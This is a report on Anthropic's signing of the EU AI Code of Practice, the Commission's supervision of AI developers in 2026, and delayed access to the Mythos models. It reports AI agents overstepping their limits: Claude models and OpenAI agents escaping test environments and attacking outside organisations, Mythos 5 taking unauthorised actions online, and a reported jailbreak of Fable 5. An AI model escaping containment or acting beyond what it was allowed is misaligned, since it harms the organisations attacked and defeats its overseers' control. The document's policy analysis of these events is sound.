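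Meta refused on 18 July. Around the same time, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but still had to read the documents (republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Anthropic, which had not yet taken a public position, announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. By then it was joining two of its main competitors, so it ran little risk of signing alone.

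Google announced its decision on 30 July and xAI on 31 July, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). On 1 August the European Commission published a list of 26 signatories, which Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the same day. Meta was still absent from the Commission's list in September 2026.

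| Company | Date in July 2025 | Decision | Conditions or objections it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | Sign | The member states' AI Board had to approve the text |
| Meta | 18 | Refuse | Legal uncertainty; duties beyond the AI Act |
| Anthropic | 21 | Sign | No specific objection; wanted the Code to stay flexible |
| Google | 30 | Sign | Copyright rules, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
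| xAI | 31 | Sign the safety chapter only | Copyright rules; other parts harmful to innovation |

Google acknowledged in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text improved on earlier drafts, but warned that the Act and the Code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

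### Meta's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quoted his two main complaints, that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that the Code would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

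Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation, according to TipRanks. The unease therefore extended beyond American technology companies. But a company could want a delay and still sign the Code, as Mistral did.

His complaint about scope has some merit. Officially the Code adds no duties to those in the Act, but its methods can be stricter than the Act requires. For example, the final Code requires outside evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper from the drafting period, pointed out that a recital of the Act lets developers choose between internal and external tests.

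The argument about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta has to obey the Act either way. By refusing to sign, Meta gained the freedom to choose how to comply but gave up the more predictable route.

Meta had also opposed the Code long before the final version. In February 2025 Kaplan called it "unworkable and infeasible" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, described Meta as refusing to sign without significant changes.

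The drafters made significant changes that spring. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, as Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. The draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. Meta still refused to sign, either because the changes did not address its main objections or because it had reasons that no redrafting could address.

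### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for signing the Code. It had already called for rules requiring developers to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it thought the Code provided a baseline for this. It also saw the Code's required safety frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Finally, it thought safety rules could be flexible enough to protect innovation.

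Anthropic illustrated the need for flexibility with its own policy, which it had refined several times in almost two years. The latest revision clarified which attackers one of its security standards covered, after the company had come to understand the threats better. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical details into law. But flexibility also lets a company weaken its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

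Anthropic's announcement also discussed the economic benefits of AI. It cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, and named European organisations already benefiting from the technology, such as the European Parliament and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Anthropic qualified its support by saying that the Act and the Code would help Europe "if thoughtfully implemented". The announcement did not mention copyright, which xAI objected to most and which was one of Google's main concerns.

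### Opposition from the US administration

Anthropic signed despite the Trump administration's opposition to the Code. In April 2025, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code "excessively burdensome" and asking it to withdraw the text, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the mission also wanted the EU to pause the AI Act. In February, the administration had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined large American technology companies.

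On 30 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that American companies had to sign the Code to access the European market, and called this "unfortunate". Bertuzzi (2025), in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*, reported that a former EU policymaker strongly rejected his account.

Only the Act is compulsory, so Kratsios was wrong if he meant that a company had to sign the Code to sell in Europe. He had a better case if he meant that the Commission had made refusal unattractive. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) said that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

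Anthropic's decision to sign was not especially brave, despite the administration's hostility. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, and the White House could hardly single out Anthropic for a decision that most of the American industry had made.

### Conviction

Anthropic's comments on the drafts would be the best evidence of whether it signed out of conviction. Its public enthusiasm would be much more persuasive if it had argued for stricter duties, particularly ones that would be expensive or inconvenient for Anthropic itself. If it had privately tried to weaken the duties, its signature would look more like acceptance of a text it had helped to soften.

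Anthropic is not known to have published any such comments. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it was among the companies invited to special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Nearly half of the invited companies, fifteen in all, were American, while some 350 other organisations had no access. Anthropic therefore had a better opportunity to influence the text than most participants, but the invitation does not show what it argued for.

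The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential industry document in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows what a revealing submission might contain. In it, a group of model providers called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line". They wanted evaluators to use a model only through its programming interface, as customers do, and to have no right to publish their results. They also objected to repeating evaluations every six months whether or not a model had changed.

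Anthropic is not known to have endorsed the paper. If it did, that would count heavily against the view that it signed the Code out of conviction, because outside testing is one of the few ways to check a developer's safety claims. Its later conduct supports that view, since by June 2026 it was giving AISI much deeper access to Mythos 5 than customers get. But that access was voluntary, and a company can give deep access to testers it trusts while opposing a general duty to admit them.

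Some older evidence also suggests that Anthropic signed out of conviction. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before it had any legal duties under the AI Act, so it is unlikely to have invented an interest in safety frameworks to please Brussels. OpenAI, its closest competitor, could say something similar. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* cites the company's own safety policy from 2023 and its practice of publishing system cards. A history of voluntary safety work may help explain why both companies signed, but it does not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

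### The cost of signing

If Anthropic signed mainly because following the Code took little extra work, one would expect it to have needed few new staff, tests or documents. It had already done some of this work for its existing policy and system cards, and it emphasised the continuity between its existing practices and the Code. It still had more to do where the Code went beyond its policy, for example on manipulation and copyright.

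Signing should, however, be compared with complying with the Act in some other way. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that a company outside the Code would need to make extensive efforts to show that its alternative was sufficient. Nemitz is a retired Commission official and both writers wanted a strong Code, so they had reason to stress the drawbacks of refusing, but their point follows from how the Act works. Anthropic could have submitted its own policy as an alternative, but it would have had to fill the same gaps and then defend the result without an approved text to rely on.

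This makes cost a strong explanation, whether or not Anthropic was sincere. It also fits Google's decision to sign a Code that it openly disliked. Anthropic has not published an estimate of its compliance costs, so the size of the saving is unknown.

### Lighter supervision and common rules

Signatories could also expect better treatment from their new regulator. Kroet reported in July 2025 that companies outside the Code would face more inspections, and the AI Office promised signatories leniency during the first year. This gave every developer considering the Code a clear incentive to sign.

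A common standard could also benefit Anthropic because it already spends money on risk assessment, and rules that make competitors do the same would reduce its disadvantage. The Act already applied to both Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's signature could not bind Meta to the Code. But the more developers follow the Code, the more likely officials are to use it as the benchmark for judging the methods of those that don't.

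Nemitz and Oueslati, who support the Code, argued that American courts might treat a failure to follow it as negligence, and that the Commission could make it the official way of assessing compliance even if the companies did not sign. The argument about American courts is a prediction, and Anthropic did not mention liability when it announced its decision.

Companies could also ask for concessions in return for signing, because some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology companies supported it, according to Nemitz and Oueslati. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those companies the Code would be "a joke". There is no publicly known evidence that Anthropic made such a bargain or pressed for tougher treatment of companies that stayed out, which would help establish that it was seeking an advantage.

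Anthropic's motives are hard to separate because they can support each other. Its later argument against pausing on its own is also a principled reason to want common rules, and those rules protect its business. Cost and lighter supervision are enough to explain why it signed. Conviction may help explain why it welcomed the Code without a list of complaints like the one Google attached to its decision.

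### Copyright and open models

Some commentators thought copyright might explain Meta's refusal. InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice* cited an analysis in the technology magazine Engadget, which noted that the Code prohibits training on pirated material. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books. Signing could have meant changing how Meta collected data, or facing awkward questions about the data it had already used.

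Copyright exposure alone does not distinguish the two companies, because Anthropic faced it too. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was lawful "fair use", but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Four weeks later, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code.

xAI's decision is further evidence against the copyright explanation. It rejected the copyright chapter and signed the one on safety. Meta could presumably have done the same if copyright had been its only serious objection, but it stayed out of the Code altogether.

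Open models better explain why the two companies differed. Meta had built its AI strategy around releasing models whose parameters anyone can download, while Anthropic keeps Claude on servers that it or its partners control. In February 2025 Kaplan complained that the Code would create "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) presented open-source AI as the way for Europe to realise its potential.

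If Anthropic discovers that criminals are misusing Claude, it can block their accounts, strengthen its filters or withdraw the model. Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. The providers' paper on the second draft argued that monitoring a model after its retirement would be especially difficult for open-source developers. The Code relies on monitoring, updating and, if necessary, restricting models, so it suits Anthropic's business much better than Meta's.

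Like Meta, Mistral releases downloadable models, so an open-model strategy did not make signing impossible. Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. The two companies are closely comparable only if Mistral's models were powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter, because developers of smaller models have far fewer duties.

Politics may account for some of the rest. Nemitz and Oueslati thought American companies were threatening not to sign, both to weaken the Code and to show support for the Trump administration. Meta's early refusal fits that interpretation, though Meta could equally have concluded from the early drafts that the Code would never suit open models. The two companies may also differ in how concerned they are about safety, but the decisions of July 2025 are poor evidence of this, since companies that thought the Code would damage innovation signed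 it too.

### The role of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic's announcement also said that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum play a critical role" in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic founded in 2023 with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Calling it "third-party" overstates its independence, because it is separate from any single member but not from the companies whose models need testing.

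Giving an industry group a large role has practical advantages. Developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else and can compare methods they would not want to publish, such as tests for help with biological weapons. *Key Considerations on the third draft* argued, as AISI has, that evaluation science was still young, and added that few outside experts could assess large-scale risks at the model level. An industry group can revise a test within weeks of finding a flaw, whereas the AI Office may take up to two years to review the Code.

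The main objection is that companies would be helping to write the standards they have to meet. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) made the same complaint about other parts of the AI Act, saying that large technology companies were writing the technical standards behind closed doors. The danger may be greater under the Code because it leaves developers to define acceptable risk. If the Forum's members agreed on a weak standard, each of them could meet it and tell the AI Office that it had followed the industry's best practice.

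The objection is stronger for deciding how much danger the public should accept than for working out how to get the most dangerous abilities out of a model during a test. Developers are well placed to design such a test method, and outsiders can check it if the Forum publishes it. How much danger to accept is a political judgement, and the companies that profit from a release have an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic's announcement did not distinguish between the two tasks. The Code allows the AI Office to do so, but only if the Office has enough experts to question the methods that the industry proposes.

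## How has the European Commission supervised Anthropic since it signed?

For the first year after Anthropic signed the Code, the European Commission supervised it through informal talks. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand answers, and it has since sent Anthropic formal questions about its safety practices and about the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. By the start of December 2026 the Commission had not announced a finding that Anthropic had broken the AI Act, an evaluation of a Claude model or a fine.

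### A year of informal talks

Anthropic's duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. In June 2026 Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, had said in a reply that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August. Until then the AI Office depended on Anthropic's cooperation, much as AISI does in Britain.

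Little is publicly known about the talks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later said the Commission had held close dialogue with some developers. The Commission did not name them. Anthropic was probably one of them, because the AI Office had promised to help signatories carry out their commitments that year.

The Commission also runs a taskforce for companies that signed the Code. Its third meeting dealt with the safety chapter, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Participants discussed how to estimate when models might reach higher capability levels, and how to identify ways a model could manipulate people. The second subject was relevant to Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy does not include manipulation among its main thresholds.

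Three documents should show how a company like Anthropic complies: a safety framework, a summary of its training content, and a copyright policy. In December 2025, four months after its duties began, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which apparently covers the EU as well as California.

It is less clear how Anthropic has handled the other two documents, the training summary and the copyright policy. Only the summary has to be public, according to the National Law Review, so Anthropic can comply without showing the policy to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also has until August 2027 to bring older Claude models into compliance. The Commission is not known to have published an assessment of either document.

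The AI Office had limited staff to check such documents. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be 78 safety staff, fewer than the 100 called for by the nine experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter.

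### The powers since 2 August 2026

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes how these powers build on each other:

1. The Commission sends a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn the provider that it can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
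2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. The Commission can require the provider to correct the problem. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. The Commission can fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or through negligence. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

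The Commission can impose a fine without going through the first three steps. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The AI Office has further powers over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as the Claude app. It can inspect the provider's premises and interview people there. It can also request information in two ways. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. A request that the Commission issues by formal decision carries stronger penalties, including for incomplete answers.

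Requests about models are legally binding, according to Mondaq. But *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, applied the distinction between simple and formal requests to the Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic as well, and said it was not publicly known which kind they were.

### The first requests, on 29 August

The AI Office used its new powers within four weeks of gaining them, sending two sets of requests on 29 August 2026. The two sets covered different subjects and went to different recipients.

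The first set of questions concerned safety and went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office asked how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they used outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the security question included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. The safety chapter that Anthropic signed covers all three subjects.

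The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The AI Office told them to supply the summaries and explain how they followed EU copyright law. It wanted copyright holders to be able to check whether developers had used their work and, if so, exercise their rights. Anthropic was probably not in this group, since it had signed the Code's copyright chapter and had presumably taken part in the talks.

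The Commission did not at first name any recipient. In September Virkkunen said only that the requests had not gone to every provider, because some had already been in close dialogue with officials. It was therefore unclear whether Anthropic's cooperation had spared it a formal request.

On 9 October she named Anthropic and OpenAI in an interview. The German news agency dpa, in a report published as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), wrote that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after cyber-attacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Anthropic more likely received the safety set, because dpa linked the demand to the attacks. But the report also mentioned the 30 or more companies, which could suggest that Anthropic faced questions about copyright.

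Five days later, Virkkunen told reporters at an AI summit in Dublin that the EU had sent requests to all major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. This is hard to reconcile with her September statement that some providers had not received one. The AI Office may have sent more requests in the meantime, or she may have been imprecise.

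She also complained that companies under competitive pressure were not spending enough time and money on testing. In the dpa interview she had suggested that some of the industry's warnings about its own products might be marketing, but said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it.

### Anthropic's incidents and the questions of November

On 30 July, three days before the Commission's new powers began, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins at three organisations. They happened during tests that were supposed to run in closed environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, a review apparently prompted by an incident at OpenAI earlier that month.

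In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a report by the Portuguese business news site ECO.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over these events. According to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, also called the requests an investigation, although a request for information is a preliminary step and does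 not imply that the Commission has found a breach.

The date is also unclear. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent Anthropic and OpenAI specific questions about the incidents. In Dublin in October she had described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. The October news was therefore probably that Anthropic had received one of the August requests, and the detailed questions about its incidents came three weeks later.

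| Sent in 2026 | Recipients | Subject | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Developers of some of the most advanced models, apparently including Anthropic and OpenAI | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | Companies had replied by 9 November; AI Office was analysing the answers |
| 29 August | More than 30 companies, not named | Copyright and summaries of training data | No outcome announced |
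| 6 November | Anthropic and OpenAI | Incidents in which models escaped from tests | No reply published |

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the AI Office's latest questions to the companies. The office asked them to account for every case in which a model had escaped from its test environment, and to say whether any had affected the EU. It also asked how they had since changed the way they assess risks and keep their models safe and secure. Virkkunen had said in Lisbon that officials also wanted to know which models were responsible.

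She said that the companies had reported incidents, as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

Anthropic's experience supports that last point, since it discovered its three incidents only when it reviewed old test runs. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, which is a weakness because a developer that monitors its tests badly may have nothing to report for months and still meet every deadline. By asking about every escape and the changes Anthropic has made since, the AI Office can check whether Anthropic's monitoring is good enough and whether its reports were on time.

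### What the scientific panel does

The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, helped the AI Office with the November questions. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and the others come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter.

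According to the European Commission, the panel's main tasks are to warn the AI Office about systemic risks and to advise it on classifying and evaluating models. A formal warning, or alert, needs a simple majority. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request corrective measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The panel is not known to have issued one about Claude.

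On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The agenda also covered how easily people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to Punto Informatico, she mentioned incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations in her opening speech.

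The experts told her that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. After the meeting, they contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The panel gives the AI Office expertise that it would struggle to hire quickly. But its members have signed a confidentiality declaration, so outsiders may never learn which questions they proposed or how they rate Anthropic's answers. The panel met again on 23 November, when the AI Office briefed it on its first enforcement actions.

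### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can enforce the Act in such cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It has no provision for a test that becomes a real attack because its supposedly closed environment was not closed.

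Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought lawmakers had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and he found it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out. He reasoned that a company normally puts a product on the market or into service by choosing to supply it, and that nobody chose to supply these agents to the organisations they attacked.

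An unnamed Commission official quoted by Euronews gave the opposing view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The two sides agree that the Act does not cover an ordinary test inside a developer's own systems, but disagree about whether an escape ends the exemption. On the wording alone, Scannell has the better argument for a model that has never been on sale, because the exemption runs until a company places the model on the market, not until the model affects the market. The virus comparison is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it does not show that the Act contains one.

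The exception for real-world tests could give the Commission a stronger case. An agent that attacks a real company is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its testers intended. Scannell's side could answer that the exception is meant for trials that a developer plans. The Commission can also appeal to the law's purpose. Its publication *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. It would be odd if a company had to address that risk but faced no consequences when it lost control of a model during a test.

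The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates around the world and has customers in the EU. The argument may be harder to apply to Anthropic, for three reasons.

The Commission would first need to show that Anthropic's incidents affected the EU. If all three organisations operated outside the EU and had no European customers, the incidents would not meet the official's test. This may be why the AI Office asked about effects on the EU.

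The dates of the tests also matter because the dispute rests on the assumption that the models had not yet been released. If Anthropic was testing a model that European customers could already use, it would struggle to rely on an exemption for work before release, and the Commission might not need the broader interpretation.

Anthropic found and disclosed its incidents before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Its duties under the Act already applied, but its lawyers could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could avoid that argument by focusing on what Anthropic has done since then, which would also fit its question about changes in safety practices.

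The AI Office can reasonably ask how Anthropic contains and monitors models, even if the Act doesn't cover the tests in which the incidents happened. Anthropic has models on the European market and must assess their risks and protect them against cyber-attack, and officials can ask these questions to check that it does. Whether the Act covers the tests would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine Anthropic for an escape. The official's remark does not settle that, and the EU's courts would have the final say if Anthropic challenged a fine.

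The outcome would also affect the AI Office's power over future models. Developers often test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which can make an escape especially dangerous. If Scannell's interpretation holds, the AI Office would have no power over the escape itself and would have to rely on the developer's duties for the models it already sells. If the Commission's holds, a developer in California could face a European fine for a failed test of a model it had never offered in Europe.

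### The position in December 2026

Anthropic is not known to have published its reply to the November questions or a view on whether the Act covers its tests. It probably received the August safety requests, and if so it has answered them, because Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had replied. The Commission has not published the answers, and Virkkunen did not say when the AI Office would finish analysing them.

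Asked about the next step, she said that the Commission always started with requests for information but could also open investigations. Her answer suggests that she did not consider the requests a formal investigation. She also said that several American states were making their own inquiries. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarised.

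Some member states want the EU to prepare for worse incidents. In November, before the first meeting of EU leaders devoted to AI, Finland and Estonia called for an EU response plan for serious incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators who had already passed security checks.

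Finland and Estonia also wanted Europe to have its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The AI Office would need that capacity if it found Anthropic's answers insufficient and decided to test Claude itself. It can now insist on access, but it would still need people who can bring out a model's most dangerous abilities and a test environment more secure than the ones Claude has already escaped.

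## Why was access to the Mythos models delayed or withdrawn in 2026?

The American government cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and probably helped keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers in September. Anthropic's own caution may account for some of the other delays, since the company has only ever offered the Mythos models to selected users. AISI was among the first to get access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for a model that Anthropic had released in June.

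| Date in 2026 | London | Brussels | Washington and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes its test of Mythos Preview | EU apparently seeking access | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations |
| 9 June | AISI has already tested Mythos 5 | No confirmed access | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 12 June | AISI's position unclear | ENISA cut off | Commerce Department issues export order |
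| 25 July | AISI is running Mythos 5 | No confirmed access | Order lifted by now, or AISI exempt |
| 1 September | AISI has not received Mythos 5.1 | ENISA has not received it either | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations |
| 10 September | No change | Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | No change |
| 24 September | Ministers do not confirm any wider loss of access | No change | Politico reports a White House request to withhold new models from AISI |
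| 12 October | Minister announces that AISI is testing the latest models | No change | Press reports that the White House has reversed its policy |

### AISI's head start in April

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous to release to the public. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, through a programme called Glasswing. AISI tested the model before its launch and published its results the same month.

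The test attracted attention abroad. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. She wanted Britain to cooperate on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. On 30 June AISI published a joint statement with Germany on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. EU governments could therefore learn about Mythos from AISI, but only what it was able to share.

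The EU had no confirmed access of its own. It is unclear when it began asking for access, because BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a French digital business site, gives two dates. The five months of talks in the headline would have started in April, but the text gives June as the start. Both could be right if officials first asked for Mythos Preview and then for Mythos 5 when it came out.

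Neither Anthropic nor the Commission is known to have explained why the UK got access before the EU. The most likely reason is experience. AISI had been testing Claude for almost two years and had specialist staff and simulated networks for the work, while ENISA had no known record of testing Claude. Anthropic also benefited from AISI's tests, which could find weaknesses for the company to fix before a launch.

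### The export order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic the order on 12 June, three days after the launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the justification was concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American national security. The same phrase appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to restrict exports of such technologies, so Lutnick seems to have relied on export law rather than AI safety law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

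The order applied to every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law can apply inside the country because letting a foreigner use a controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the order did not require Anthropic to turn the models off for Americans. But Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all of them. Its other models remained available.

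The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic, which disagreed with them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak.

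Anthropic said the order was probably a misunderstanding. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

AISI's interim findings on Fable 5, which Anthropic published three days before the order, allow a partial check of this account. AISI had found gaps in the filters, but not the kind of general bypass that would have made the order easier to justify. The Commerce Department may have known of something worse, but it is not known to have published its own evidence.

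### Who lost access in June?

Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, which was apparently outside the order. Constantin reported that the cybersecurity company Dragos and the networking company Cisco had confirmed they still had it. She thought access depended on the export rule rather than on how deserving or trustworthy an organisation was.

She also reported that ENISA had been cut off. It is unclear what the agency lost, because the Commission did not confirm any access until September and had been negotiating until then. ENISA may have had brief access before the order, or an arrangement that had not yet taken effect.

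AISI's position is even less clear. Its staff work for a foreign government, so the order would have covered most of them unless they had an exemption, and no exemption is publicly known. AISI was still trying to break Fable 5's filters when the model went on sale on 9 June. If it lost access on 12 June, it had only three days after the release to continue that work. It is not known to have published final findings on the filters.

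Four days after the order, Narayan told Parliament that AISI "has early access" and could test the risks. He was replying to an MP who feared that dependence on American companies had made Britain vulnerable. He was speaking about AISI's work in general, so his answer doesn't show whether AISI could use Mythos 5 that week.

The United States later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic gradually restored access, according to BDM. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it began the tests in which the model took unauthorised actions on the open internet. Any interruption to AISI's access therefore lasted at most about six weeks.

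The episode mattered even to organisations that got the model back. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes an August white paper which argued that the American government had shown it could have powerful models withdrawn from service. Attackers and defenders increasingly rely on such models, so this power could threaten Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure.

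### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quoted him as crediting "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted that ENISA had waited three months longer than the first selected partners. By 10 September Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most powerful model, because Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days earlier.

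The export order can explain only part of the wait. It does not explain any delay before 12 June or, if it had ended by 25 July, the last six or seven weeks. American companies were also able to supply ENISA, since Regnier said it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had been released only a week before. This suggests that something in the talks with Anthropic caused the delay, perhaps the company's stricter control of the Mythos models or a disagreement over terms. Neither side has said publicly what held up the talks.

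### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

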